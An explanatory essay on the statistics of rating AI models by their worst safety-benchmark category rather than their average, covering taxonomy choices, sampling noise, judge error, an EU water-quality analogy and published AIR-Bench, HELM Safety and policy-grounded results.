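For the models in the public data, anyone can check how much lower the worst score gets when categories are split. Stanford NLP hosts separate AIR-Bench score tables for all four levels, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* provides the grades of 66 models on 7,723 individual items. If the items were spread evenly over the 314 types of risk at the bottom level, each type would have about 25, so one unsafe response would lower its score by about 0.04.

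### Responses that cause a different kind of harm

Sorting responses by their prompts' categories mislabels those that do a different kind of harm. AILuminate's human annotators only decide whether a response is unacceptable under any of the hazards, without having to choose which. Some responses belong in two categories, such as one that endorses violent crime against people of a particular race.

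*AILuminate* suggests that later versions could identify the hazard in the response itself. This could change each category's failure rate. Suppose a test has 1,000 privacy prompts and 1,000 toxicity prompts. A model responds unsafely to 100 of the privacy prompts, leaking data in 60 cases and insulting somebody in the other 40. It also responds to 50 of the toxicity prompts with insults, which makes 60 leaks and 90 insults. A tester who sorts unsafe responses by their content might divide each total by all 2,000 prompts, since any prompt could have produced either harm.

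| | Privacy | Toxicity | Both merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by prompt | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| Sorted by response | 0.97 | 0.955 | 0.925 |

The worst category changes from privacy to toxicity. The effect of merging also reverses. When the tester sorts by prompt, merging raises the minimum from 0.90 to 0.925. When the tester sorts by response, merging reduces it from 0.955 to 0.925, because the unsafe rates of 3% and 4.5% now add up instead of averaging out. (If some responses did both kinds of harm, the merged rate would be lower than the sum, but never lower than the higher of the two.)

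Splitting then makes a model look safer. If the tester divided the 90 insults into five equally common kinds, each would score 0.991, and the minimum would rise to privacy's 0.97. A tester who wants a cautious rating should therefore be wary of combining response-based scores with many narrow categories. If the worry is misuse, sorting by prompt suits the minimum better, because it measures how often someone seeking a certain kind of help receives something unsafe.

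Sorting by prompt still misses harms that span two categories. The v0.5 team wanted each prompt to fit only one hazard, so it left terrorism out of its weapons prompts, even though it thought much of the weapons hazard was related to terrorism. A model that was unsafe only when a prompt combined the two could have done well on both tests.

### Who gains from the choice

If A's developers designed the test, they could merge privacy, toxicity and bias into one reasonable-sounding category called personal harms. If the three had equal numbers of prompts, A would score 0.83 on the new category and B would score 0.81. These would be their lowest scores, so A would rank first. Merging privacy with any two other categories would also put A first, but merging it with only one would not.

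Someone who wanted B to look bad could split a category instead. Suppose toxicity has 1,000 prompts, including 200 about religion, and all 180 of B's unsafe responses are to those 200. If those 200 prompts became a separate category, B would score 0.10 on it. A has only 50 unsafe responses on toxicity, so it would score at least 0.75 on the new category, and its lowest category score would stay at 0.62. Whoever controls the taxonomy can also drop a category, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

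The people who choose categories often have an interest in the results. A working group open to anyone chose AILuminate's hazards by consensus, and the paper's contributors include employees of Google and Meta, which also develop models. That isn't evidence that anyone steered the choice, and rival developers may even guard against this, because merging categories can help one company's model and hurt another's ranking. But *AILuminate* acknowledges that there was no public comment period, when outsiders could have objected.

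The simplest defence is to fix the taxonomy before testing any models, so that testers can't use the results to choose a merger that helps a model or a split that hurts it. Exclusions should also be decided before testing. AILuminate lets people leave out sexual content or specialised advice where these aren't relevant. This is sensible for an adult fiction service, but someone who made the decision after seeing a low score could use the exclusion to hide a poor result.

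Publishing the categories early helps developers prepare for the test. The v0.5 rules forbid developers from studying the topics within each hazard and training a model to refuse them selectively, and AILuminate keeps its official prompts secret. Neither measure guarantees that the taxonomy is a good one.

Testers should also justify how finely they divide harms. v0.5 included a hazard if it was widely recognised as illegal or posed particularly high risks to society or individuals. These criteria justify including a harm, but they don't determine whether it needs its own category. A more useful test is whether good results on one kind of harm should make up for bad results on another. Few people would let careful answers about adult sex crimes offset dangerous answers about child abuse, which is a good reason to separate them, as v0.5 did.

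This test can justify a lot of splitting. Protecting people's bank details doesn't help someone whose stalker gets her address, so A's privacy category should probably be split in two. A model that treats most religious groups decently but abuses one of them would be a reason to divide hate by group, and then perhaps by country. In practice, testers have to stop at some point because each category has too few prompts. Having so few prompts also tends to lower the minimum further through chance alone.

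Since no single level of detail is clearly right, testers can report the minimum at several. For A and B, with equal numbers of prompts in the four categories, the results would be:

| Level of detail | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test as one category | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Four categories | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Four categories, with privacy split in half | 0.34 | 0.80 |

Model A's rating drops sharply twice, both times because of privacy, while Model B's barely changes. A buyer still has to decide which level matters, but can see that B's lead doesn't depend on splitting privacy and that it disappears if the tester merges all the categories. For a nested taxonomy such as AIR 2024, reporting the rating at every level takes only three more numbers per model.

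## How measurement noise distorts the minimum

Splitting a category leaves fewer prompts in each part, so chance affects the scores more. Even a model that is equally safe in every category will get slightly different scores, because some categories happen to contain more of the prompts it fails on. These differences partly cancel out in an average, but the minimum is the score of the unluckiest category, so it tends to fall below the model's true level of safety.

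### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Suppose a model's observed scores in two categories are a and b. The lower one equals their average minus half the gap between them:

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

The lower of two measured scores equals their average minus half the gap between them. Random errors cancel out in the average over many measurements, but the gap is never negative, so if both categories have the same true score μ, the minimum is too low on average by half the expected gap. If the errors are also independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 2σ/√π, so the expected minimum is μ − σ/√π, or about μ − 0.56σ.

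Suppose a model has the same true score μ in each of k categories, and each category has n independent prompts. The standard deviation of each measured score is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/n), and the expected minimum of the measured scores is μ − cσ, where c grows with k. The table gives results for a model whose true score is 0.95 in every category.

| Categories | c | Expected minimum, 100 prompts each | Expected minimum, 1,000 prompts each |
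|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 0.921 | 0.941 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.914 | 0.939 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.909 | 0.937 |

With 12 categories of 100 prompts each, the model would get a rating of about 0.91, even though its true score is at least 0.95 in every category. The category average on the same test is unbiased and has a standard error of 0.006.

The minimum's standard deviation in this example is about 0.012, a third of its bias. A tester who repeated the whole test with new prompts would probably get another rating near 0.91, and could easily mistake the agreement for a sign of accuracy.

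Halving the bias takes four times as many prompts. With 12 equally safe categories, a tester would need about 1,260 prompts in each to bring the bias below 0.01. The bias is much larger with very fine taxonomies. If a model had a true score of 0.95 on all 314 types of risk in AIR 2024, and each type had 25 prompts, its lowest measured score would be about 0.79 on average. Minimum scores from tests with different numbers of categories or prompts are therefore hard to compare, even if the prompts are equally difficult.

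### When the categories aren't alike

The bias almost disappears when one category is clearly the worst. Suppose a model's true score is 0.80 in one of 12 categories and 0.95 in the others, with 100 prompts in each. The weak category will nearly always score lowest, so the expected minimum is close to 0.80. The rating is still noisy, because it depends on only 100 of the 1,200 responses. Its standard error is 0.04, about six times that of the average.

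Noise lowers the ratings of models that score evenly across categories more than those of uneven models, although the minimum is supposed to favour even models. For example, one model might have a true score of 0.80 in each of four categories, and another 0.78 in one category and 0.95 in the other three. The even model has the higher true minimum. With 100 prompts per category, however, its observed minimum averages about 0.76, while the uneven model's averages about 0.78. The uneven model would get the higher rating in roughly two tests out of three.

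The same effect would narrow model B's lead over model A. With 100 prompts per category, B's expected minimum is about 0.77 instead of 0.80, while A's stays at 0.62.

Categories with few prompts also come last more often than they should. If a model is equally safe in 12 categories, and one has 100 prompts while the others have 1,000, the small one will have the lowest score about three times in ten. If every category had the same number of prompts, it would come last one time in 12. The small category will have the highest score just as often as the lowest, but only the lowest score counts toward the rating.

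So far the errors have been independent, but categories can share errors. The v0.5 team put phrases from different hazards into a common set of sentence templates, and a template that confuses a model could lower several scores together. If the errors in any two categories have a correlation of r, the bias of the minimum shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), because a shared error doesn't make one category look worse than another. With r at 0.5, the bias in the example with 12 categories falls from 0.036 to 0.025. The average becomes less precise, however, because shared errors don't cancel out, and its standard error rises from 0.006 to 0.016.

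### A handful of responses in MLCommons v0.5

Sampling noise matters most for rare failures. On weapons, the reference model in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* gave only about seven unsafe responses to 2,290 prompts. The grades at the safe end of the scale are therefore very narrow:

| Unsafe responses on weapons | Grade |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Low risk |
| 3 | Moderate-low risk |
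| 4 or more | Moderate risk or worse |

A model that would average three unsafe responses on one hazard across repeated MLCommons tests, each with 2,290 new independent prompts, belongs in the moderate-low grade but would get it only 22% of the time. It would be rated low risk 42% of the time and moderate or worse 35% of the time. The overall grade is the lowest of seven hazard grades, so even if the model were certain to do well on the other six, it would have a 35% chance of being rated below moderate-low overall.

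The reference rate is just as uncertain. A count of seven unsafe responses is compatible with a long-run average from about three to 14. If the reference model had given one more unsafe response, a tested model with four would have moved from moderate to moderate-low without any change in its own answers.

Taking the worst of three candidate reference models creates an opposite bias, because the highest of three noisy unsafe rates tends to be too high. If all three candidates averaged seven unsafe responses, the highest count would average about nine, and the tested models would look safer by comparison. The two biases won't cancel exactly, since the first depends on the number of hazards and the second on the number of reference models.

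These calculations treat the prompts as independent, but they weren't, because many used the same phrase. The team's 725 phrases average about 104 per hazard. If weapons had that many, each phrase would appear in about 22 prompts. A model that refuses a question about nerve gas in one wording will probably refuse it in most of the other 21, so those add little information. All seven unsafe responses from the reference model could have come from a single phrase.

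Statisticians account for correlated responses by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (b − 1)r, where b is the number of prompts per phrase and r is the correlation between responses to the same phrase. If r were 0.2, the 2,290 weapons prompts would provide about as much information as 440 independent ones.

Luck affects the results mainly through the team's choice of phrases, so running the test again with the same phrases wouldn't reveal the problem. The team set the models' temperature, which controls how much their answers vary, to 0.01, so the models would give nearly the same answers each time.

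### Errors by the judge

Larger samples reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct a judge's consistent mistakes. The v0.5 team had three people label 1,320 responses, half of which LlamaGuard had flagged as unsafe, and used the majority label. All three agreed on 85% of the responses.

| LlamaGuard's label | Annotators: unsafe | Annotators: not unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 358 | 302 |
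| Not unsafe | 88 | 572 |

The misses may matter more than the false alarms, because LlamaGuard cleared more than 95% of all responses. If the sample's error rates held across the full test, about 15% of responses would be unsafe, compared with the 4.8% that LlamaGuard flagged. This estimate is rough because the team chose the sample to cover the different models and hazards rather than at random.

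The team estimated LlamaGuard's accuracy on the full test at 85.6% by weighting the two halves of the sample in the same way. The team's own figures give 85.1%, and a judge that called every response safe would score 84.7% by this method. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when unsafe responses are uncommon, but the team considered LlamaGuard accurate enough for v0.5.

A minimum score depends on how the judge's errors are spread over the categories. If a model's true unsafe rate is u, the judge catches a share d of the unsafe responses, and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, then:

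flagged rate = d·u + f·(1 − u)

Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 8% on toxicity and 4% on privacy, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses in both. It wrongly flags 1% of safe responses on toxicity but 6% on privacy, perhaps because it marks any reply that contains a name as unsafe. The model then scores 0.919 on toxicity and 0.906 on privacy. The rating is therefore the privacy score, although the model gives unsafe responses twice as often on toxicity.

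False alarms matter more as models improve. This judge would give a perfectly safe model 0.99 on toxicity and 0.94 on privacy, and the developers could raise the privacy score only by teaching the model to avoid names. Among very safe models, the minimum would mainly measure the judge's highest false-alarm rate in any category. An average is less affected. If the judge wrongly flagged 6% of safe responses in one of 12 categories and 1% in the rest, a perfectly safe model would lose 0.014 on the average and 0.06 on the minimum.

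A lenient judge can hide the worst category. If a model gives unsafe responses to 10% of deception prompts and the judge catches only 40% of them, deception will score about 0.96 rather than 0.90.

Testers who know d and f for a category can work backwards:

true unsafe rate = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f)

For privacy, this gives (0.0936 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06), which is the correct 4%. But testers need human labels in every category to estimate d and f, and errors in those estimates add to the noise. The v0.5 sample contained only 71 flagged responses on weapons, which gives the share of correct flags only to within about 12 percentage points.

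### A worst-element rule for lakes and rivers

European water regulators have dealt with the same statistical problem for two decades. The EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, requires governments to classify the ecological status of lakes, rivers and coastal waters as high, good, moderate, poor or bad. Biologists assess several "quality elements", including algae, water plants, invertebrates and fish. Under the "one out, all out" rule, the worst element determines the class.

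*Integrated assessment of ecological status and misclassification of lakes* (Moe, Lyche Solheim and colleagues, 2015) points out that the directive only partly requires this. Under the directive, the lower of the biological and physico-chemical results must decide, but it doesn't say how to combine the biological elements. Official guidance published in 2005 recommends using the worst of them.

Ellis (2007), in *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification*, a report for the Environment Agency in England and Wales, calculated how the risk of wrongly failing a site grows with the number of elements. He imagined a site that lies exactly on the boundary between good and moderate for every element. Regulators fail it only if they are at least 95% confident that some element is below the boundary. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false failure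 with k elements is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

| Elements | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false failure | 5.0% | 9.8% | 14.3% | 18.5% | 22.6% |

With 12 elements, the chance of wrongly failing the site would be 46%. These figures already allow for measurement error in the site's favor. A minimum score makes no such allowance, so a site exactly on the boundary for five elements would fail about 97% of the time.

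The standard correction is to demand stronger evidence from each element. To keep the overall risk at 5% with m elements, regulators would test each one at a confidence level of 0.95 raised to the power 1/m, which is 99.0% for five elements. (Ellis calls this the Bonferroni method, but the formula is usually credited to Šidák.)

Tony Warn, a water-quality policy manager at the Environment Agency, objected that regulators could then add "lots of pristine clean quality elements" and so weaken the test on the one that was failing. Ellis considered this a real concern, and saw considerable merit in carefully choosing two or three elements and testing each at 95%. This would mean accepting a false-failure risk of 10 to 15% for borderline sites, which he thought reasonable because few sites are likely to be borderline on every element.

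The officials he advised also considered pooling the evidence from all the elements, which put two of five example lakes one class higher than the worst-element rule did. Geoff Phillips, who had supplied the lake data, said the comparison persuaded him to prefer the worst-element rule. He argued that phosphorus pollution might show up in the algae of one lake and the invertebrates of another, so strong evidence from a single element should be enough.

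Moe and colleagues simulated the effect of noise. They took measurements of five elements in ten Polish lakes and added random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.10 for invertebrates. They then doubled and tripled the errors. For each lake, element and level of noise, they drew 10,000 new samples and classified the lakes by four rules: the worst element, the worst element excluding invertebrates, a plain average and a weighted average.

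More noise led to significantly more misclassifications under the two worst-element rules but not under the averages. The total number of errors didn't differ significantly between the rules, but the plain worst-element rule rated lakes too low significantly more often than the averages did, and too high less often than the plain average did. The evidence that noise specifically increases the number of lakes rated too low is weaker (p = 0.062) than the paper's abstract suggests.

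The simulation also leaves out part of the bias. It counts a lake as misclassified when added noise moves it out of the class that the same rule assigned from the original measurements. Those measurements already contained errors, so the worst element may have looked worse than it was before any noise was added. The results also can't show which rule comes closest to a lake's true condition, because each rule is judged against its own original classifications.

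The ten lakes had a fixed set of elements, but *Combination of multiple biological quality elements into waterbody assessment of surface waters* (2013) varied the number, using both simulated and monitoring data. Adding elements changed the results under the worst-element rule, which was especially problematic when all the elements responded to the same kind of pollution. The rule gave acceptable results when the elements responded to different pressures and their measurements weren't very noisy. This fits the theory, because elements that respond to the same pollution are likely to have similar true scores, and the bias is largest when true scores are close.

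Poland's official water figures show how far ratings can fall as monitoring expands. *How bad is bad water?*, an article on the Polish water-management site Wodne Sprawy, reports that the share of Polish waters with good overall status fell from 7.25% in one report to 0.5% for 2014–2019 and then to 0.4%. Yet median nitrogen was the same in 2010–2015 and 2016–2021, and median phosphorus fell slightly. Meanwhile, officials classified fish in many more places, tightened some standards, and began measuring a group of flame retardants that exceed their limit almost everywhere.

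Most of this fall probably isn't due to noise. For example, the Białka Tatrzańska river lost its top rating when biologists first classified its fish, because barriers really were blocking fish migration. Adding an element can reveal a real problem or create another chance of a false alarm, and the overall percentage doesn't distinguish the two.

Defenders of the worst-element rule argue that it protects the most sensitive part of an ecosystem. Moe and colleagues criticize the rule but take this argument seriously. In Lake Dąbrowa Mała, element ratings ranged from high to poor, and giving less weight to one of the two poor elements raised the whole lake from moderate to good. Moe and colleagues also warn that officials could choose weights to get the result they want. Rating a damaged lake too high leaves the damage in place, whereas the opposite error may waste money on restoring a healthy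 one.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026), which amends the water rules, acknowledges that mercury and other widespread pollutants mask some improvements in chemical status. According to Wodne Sprawy, the European Environment Agency has therefore published chemical results both with and without these pollutants. AI testers could likewise publish results with and without a category in which they distrust the judge.

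### Intervals for a minimum

The simplest correction is to add cσ back to the observed minimum. This works if the categories are equally safe. But with 100 prompts per category, it would raise model A's rating from 0.62 to about 0.67, even though A's low score isn't due to bad luck. Testers don't know in advance whether a model's categories are equally safe.

An interval avoids this problem, but its two ends must be calculated differently. To claim that a model's true minimum is at least some value, the tester calculates an ordinary 95% lower limit for each category and reports the lowest. The tester doesn't need to correct for the number of categories, because the worst category's true score has a 95% chance of being above its own limit, and the lowest limit can't be higher than that one.

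To claim that the true minimum is at most some value, the tester needs a correction, because any of the categories could produce an upper limit that is too low. Suppose a model's true score is 0.95 in each of 12 categories, and its lowest observed score is 0.91 on 100 prompts. Without a correction, the lower limit is about 0.85 and the upper limit is about 0.947, which wrongly excludes the true value. With Šidák's correction, each category needs 99.6% confidence, and the upper limit rises to 0.96.

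Regulators can avoid Warn's objection by requiring proof that every category is good enough, instead of proof that one has failed. They then don't need the correction, and adding clean categories doesn't help the worst one. But safe models often fail for lack of evidence. With 100 prompts per category, a model with a true score of 0.95 in each of 12 categories would have less than a 1% chance of being shown to score above 0.90 in all of them. With 1,000 prompts per category, it would almost always pass.

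Many testers would use the bootstrap to estimate how much the minimum varies. They draw responses at random from the test results, with replacement, recalculate the minimum, and repeat this thousands of times. This works when one category is clearly worst. When several are nearly tied, the lowest observed score is already too low. The bootstrap treats the observed scores as the true ones, adds new noise to them, and takes the lowest again, so its minimum is lower still. If 12 categories each have a true score of 0.95 and are tested with 100 prompts each, the observed minimum averages 0.91 and the bootstrap minimum about 0.90.

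Bootstrap intervals for the minimum can be badly wrong. If the categories are exactly tied and the errors follow a bell curve, a standard 95% bootstrap interval contains the true minimum 88% of the time with two categories, 50% with four, 8% with seven and less than 0.1% with 12. Drawing samples smaller than the original can fix this in theory, but the tester has to choose their size, and the result depends on that choice.

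### Better estimates of the worst category

Partial pooling moves each category score towards the model's average, and moves it further when the scores are noisier. The adjusted score is:

average + w × (category score − average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true scores across categories, which testers estimate by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance. If noise explains all the differences between categories, w is 0 and every category gets the average score. If the observed scores have a standard deviation of 0.030 and the noise has one of 0.022, w is (0.030² − 0.022²) / 0.030², or about 0.46. A lowest score of 0.90 in a model that averages 0.95 would then become about 0.93.

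Partial pooling usually gives more accurate scores overall, but it can hide the category a cautious tester is looking for. Suppose a model scores 0.80 in one category and 0.95 in 11 others, with 100 prompts each. If we assume the same noise level in every category, w is about 0.7, and pooling raises the 0.80 to 0.84. The method assumes that the categories' true scores cluster around a common average, and a model with one serious weakness violates that assumption. A tester who cares most about such weaknesses shouldn't rely on the pooled scores alone.

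Another method is to divide the prompts in half, use one half to find the worst category, and score that category on the other half. Any bad luck that lowered the category's score in the first half doesn't affect its score in the second. But the tester may pick a category that isn't truly the worst, so the result tends to be slightly too high. For a model with true scores of 0.88 and 0.90 and 100 prompts in each category, the ordinary minimum averages about 0.871, which is below the true minimum of 0.88, and the split version averages about 0.887, which is above it.

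Splitting makes the final score less precise, because the score rests on half of one category's prompts. Testers can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results. With a test like v0.5, they should keep all the prompts built from one phrase in the same half. Otherwise a phrase that the model handles badly would appear in both halves, and its effect would carry over from one to the other.

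Testers can also report how likely each category is to be the worst. They simulate many sets of true scores that are consistent with the results and count how often each category scores lowest. With 100 prompts per category, privacy is model A's worst category with a probability above 99.9%. For model B, the probabilities are roughly a third for privacy, a quarter each for deception and bias, and a sixth for toxicity. Even with 1,000 prompts per category, the probability that privacy is model B's worst category would be only about 55%.

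These probabilities show whether the rating identifies a particular weakness, though they don't correct the rating itself. A's developers should clearly work on privacy. B's developers have little reason to prioritise any one category, and a buyer might prefer to rate B by the average of its worst few categories, because that average depends less on which category happened to come last.

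## What published test results show

Rankings by minimum and by average score might differ less for real models than for the invented models A and B. Several organisations have published separate scores for each test or category, so anyone can rank the same models both ways and compare the results.

### Two HELM leaderboards

Gilda and Gilda ranked models by mean score and again by lowest score on two leaderboards from HELM, Stanford's broad test of language models. One of them, HELM Capabilities, has 22 models and five tests, which cover hard science questions, following instructions, general knowledge, competition mathematics and realistic user requests. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On HELM Capabilities, the correlation was 0.87, and four models were in the top five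 of both rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th by mean score to 12th by lowest score because it scored only 0.28 on the mathematics test, Omni-MATH.

HELM Lite has 54 models and ten tests, including law, medicine, school mathematics and translation. The correlation between ranking models by their average and by their worst result was slightly higher, at 0.89, but the two rankings had no models in common in their top fives, and one model moved 21 places between them.

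Two rankings can correlate highly even if they share none of their top five models, because the correlation depends on all 54 models and most weak models rank below most strong ones by either rule. If the top five swapped places with the next five and nothing else changed, the correlation would still be 0.99. Buyers usually choose among the best few models, so the overlap between the top fives matters more to them than the correlation.

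These results don't show that the two rules would disagree as much about safety, because the tests mostly measure capability. Failing at competition mathematics doesn't make a model dangerous. The translation test also uses BLEU, which counts the phrases that a model's translation shares with a reference translation. Good translators often choose different words, so even good translations get low scores. Gilda and Gilda give 0.26 on translation as an example of a lowest score, while top models reach 0.97 on a multiple-choice science test. When translation is the lowest score for many models, ranking them by their lowest score largely ranks them on translation.

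Gilda and Gilda think the minimum score rewards models that "do not collapse where evaluation is hardest". "Collapse" fairly describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fall in mathematics, since other models did better on the same problems. But a BLEU score of 0.26 may belong to a good translation, so a model's lowest score isn't necessarily its worst result when the scales aren't comparable.

### Eight models on AIR-Bench

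The Future of Life Institute lists scores for eight models from 2025 in AIR-Bench's four top-level categories. The scores come from a release dated October 2, 2025, and the developers have since released newer models. The ranks in brackets are based on the scores.

| Model | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 (1) | 0.83 (1) |
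| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 (2) | 0.81 (2) |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 (3) | 0.61 (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 (4) | 0.64 (3) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.71 (5) | 0.55 (5) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 (6) | 0.29 (7) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 (7) | 0.28 (8) |
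| Grok-4 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.40 (8) | 0.30 (6) |

The rank correlation between models' average scores and their worst-category scores is 0.90. GPT-5 ranks first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet second on both, so a buyer who wanted the safest model would choose the same one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro moves ahead of Qwen3 when models are rated by their lowest category score because it leads by 0.03 on system and operational risks. Qwen3 leads by 0.05 to 0.12 in the other three categories.

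Grok-4 has the lowest score of all eight models in three of the four categories, yet it rises from last to sixth when models are ranked by their worst category instead of their average. It rises because it beats GLM-4.5-Air by 0.01 and R1 by 0.02 on system and operational risks. Gaps that small may well be noise, and the scores are rounded to two decimal places. Grok-4 trails GLM-4.5-Air by 0.29 on societal risks, but this doesn't affect either model's minimum score.

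The correlation makes the two rules look more alike than they are. In 23 of the 28 possible pairs of models, one model scores higher in all four categories, so any sensible rule would rank it higher. The two rules can only differ on the other five pairs, and they rank three of those differently: Gemini and Qwen3, Grok-4 and GLM-4.5-Air, and Grok-4 and R1. The choice of rule therefore matters quite a lot when neither model scores higher in every category.

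### Six models on HELM Safety

A second table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives HELM Safety scores from the same release for six of these companies' models. GPT-5 leads on both the average (0.98) and the minimum (0.97), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is second on both. R1 and Grok-4 are fifth and sixth on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro is third on the average, but Llama 4 Maverick passes it on the minimum by 0.66 to 0.65. The rank correlation between the average and the minimum is 0.94.

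The two rules agree here because both depend mostly on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, while scores on each of the other four tests differ by no more than 0.08. HarmBench therefore accounts for most of the differences between the averages, although it has only a fifth of the weight. Without it, all six models would average between 0.95 and 0.98.

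The two ratings can give very different impressions of a model even when they produce the same ranking. Grok-4 seems fairly safe from its average of 0.84, but it failed about 60% of HarmBench. The minimum is more useful for judging whether Grok-4 is safe enough, rather than whether it is safer than R1.

This pattern may not last. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a Stanford page with results for 81 models from a later release of the leaderboard, now marks the test as saturated, meaning the best models have nearly mastered it. Once the leading models all score close to 1 on HarmBench, their lowest scores will come from other tests. GPT-5's lowest score is already a tie between the bias test BBQ and the over-refusal test XSTest. A ranking of the newest models by their lowest scores could then depend on a few prompts about bias or on over-cautious refusals.

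### Twenty models and ten policies

The rankings differ more in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, which tested commercial models between May 21 and June 9, 2025. The company Aymara AI wrote ten safety policies and used its software to generate 25 prompts for each. It dropped 24 prompts that its automated judge had scored inconsistently, which left 226. The paper gives each model's average and lowest score across the ten policies. The rank correlation between the average and lowest scores is about 0.78.

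| Model | Average | Rank | Minimum | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 86.2% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.0% | 2 | 31.8% | 4 (tied) |
| GPT 4.1 | 85.5% | 4 | 31.8% | 4 (tied) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 8 | 40.9% | 2 (tied) |
| Mistral Small | 70.3% | 11 | 9.1% | 17 (tied) |
| Grok 3 | 68.7% | 13 | 40.9% | 2 (tied) |

Grok 3 rises the most, from 13th to joint second, because even the six models with the best averages scored below 50% on privacy and impersonation. Models averaged 24.3% there, compared with 95.7% on misinformation.

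Only 22 privacy prompts passed the checks. Grok 3 responded safely to nine and Claude Sonnet 4 to seven, so a buyer who compared the models by their lowest domain score would prefer Grok 3 because of two prompts, even though Claude Sonnet 4 averages 17 points higher across the ten domains. With 22 prompts, each privacy score has a standard error of about 10 points.

Using so few prompts also produces ties. The five models ranked second to sixth by average each gave seven safe answers out of 22, so the minimum can't separate them.

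The averages are uncertain too. The paper's pairwise comparisons found no significant difference between any two models after correction for the number of comparisons. The test used only ten observations per model, one for each domain, so it could easily have missed real differences.

### When one category sets nearly every minimum

A minimum is supposed to find each model's own weak spot. In these three sets of safety scores, it mostly finds the same one.

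| Scores | Models | Rank correlation | What set most of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 8 | 0.90 | System and operational risks (7 models) |
| HELM Safety | 6 | 0.94 | HarmBench (5 models) |
| Policy-grounded test | 20 | 0.78 | Privacy and impersonation (17 models) |

(The figure of 17 follows from the published averages and minimums. R1 did slightly worse on professional advice, and two of the weakest models did slightly worse on sexual content.)

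On AIR-Bench and HELM Safety, ranking the models by their minimum score gives exactly the same order as ranking them by a single category or test. Dropping all the other scores would not change any model's rank.

The eight models average 0.56 on system and operational risks and between 0.71 and 0.77 in the other three AIR-Bench categories. Rating models by their worst category is reasonable if they really are most dangerous on system and operational risks, but the prompts there may simply be harder, or the judge stricter. A rough correction is to subtract each category's average from the models' scores in it. Qwen3 then goes back above Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Grok-4 returns to last place by a wide margin because its societal score is 0.39 below average. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet swap places at the top.

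After this correction, ranking by minimum gives the same order as ranking by average, except for the top two. The correction has the same weaknesses as standardised scores, but it shows that both original changes in rank, Gemini's and Grok-4's, depend on using the raw scores without correction.

The privacy result also raises doubt about what should count as unsafe. Aymara's policy forbids impersonating real people without their consent, but the paper suggests that developers may see imitations of public figures as creative or satirical. One of the discarded prompts was a request for fictional legal disputes involving Taylor Swift. A model that wrote them might have been working as its developers intended.

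If testers and developers disagree about a policy, nearly every model will do badly in the category it covers, and that score will be the minimum for nearly all of them. An average dilutes the effect of the disagreement with scores from the other nine categories. The policy may still be right and the developers too permissive. But before accepting a ranking by minimum, a buyer should read the prompts in the category that decides it, which is usually much less work than reading the whole test.

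### Whether safety scores move together

If every category ranked the models in the same order, the minimum and the average would too. AIR-Bench's four categories come fairly close to this, with correlations between pairs of categories ranging from 0.89 to 0.99 across the eight models. But these models differ greatly in overall safety, which pushes the correlations up. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet are much closer overall, and GPT-5 scores 0.17 higher on system and operational risks but 0.05 lower on content safety.

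Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied a much larger group of models. They collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks, with more than 5,000 prompts in total. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It assumes that a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and on the question's difficulty. Here the students are models, and a correct answer is the response that the benchmark rewards:

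P(rewarded response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, θ is the model's ability and b is the prompt's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of giving the rewarded response. The parameter a measures how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 2, a model one unit above the prompt's difficulty gives the rewarded response about 88% of the time.

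The researchers estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying traits that could explain why some results rise and fall together. A single trait explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

- **Refusal strictness:** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end because it rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful
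- **Truthfulness:** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer
- **Contextual harm:** AdvBench and Health-ORSC

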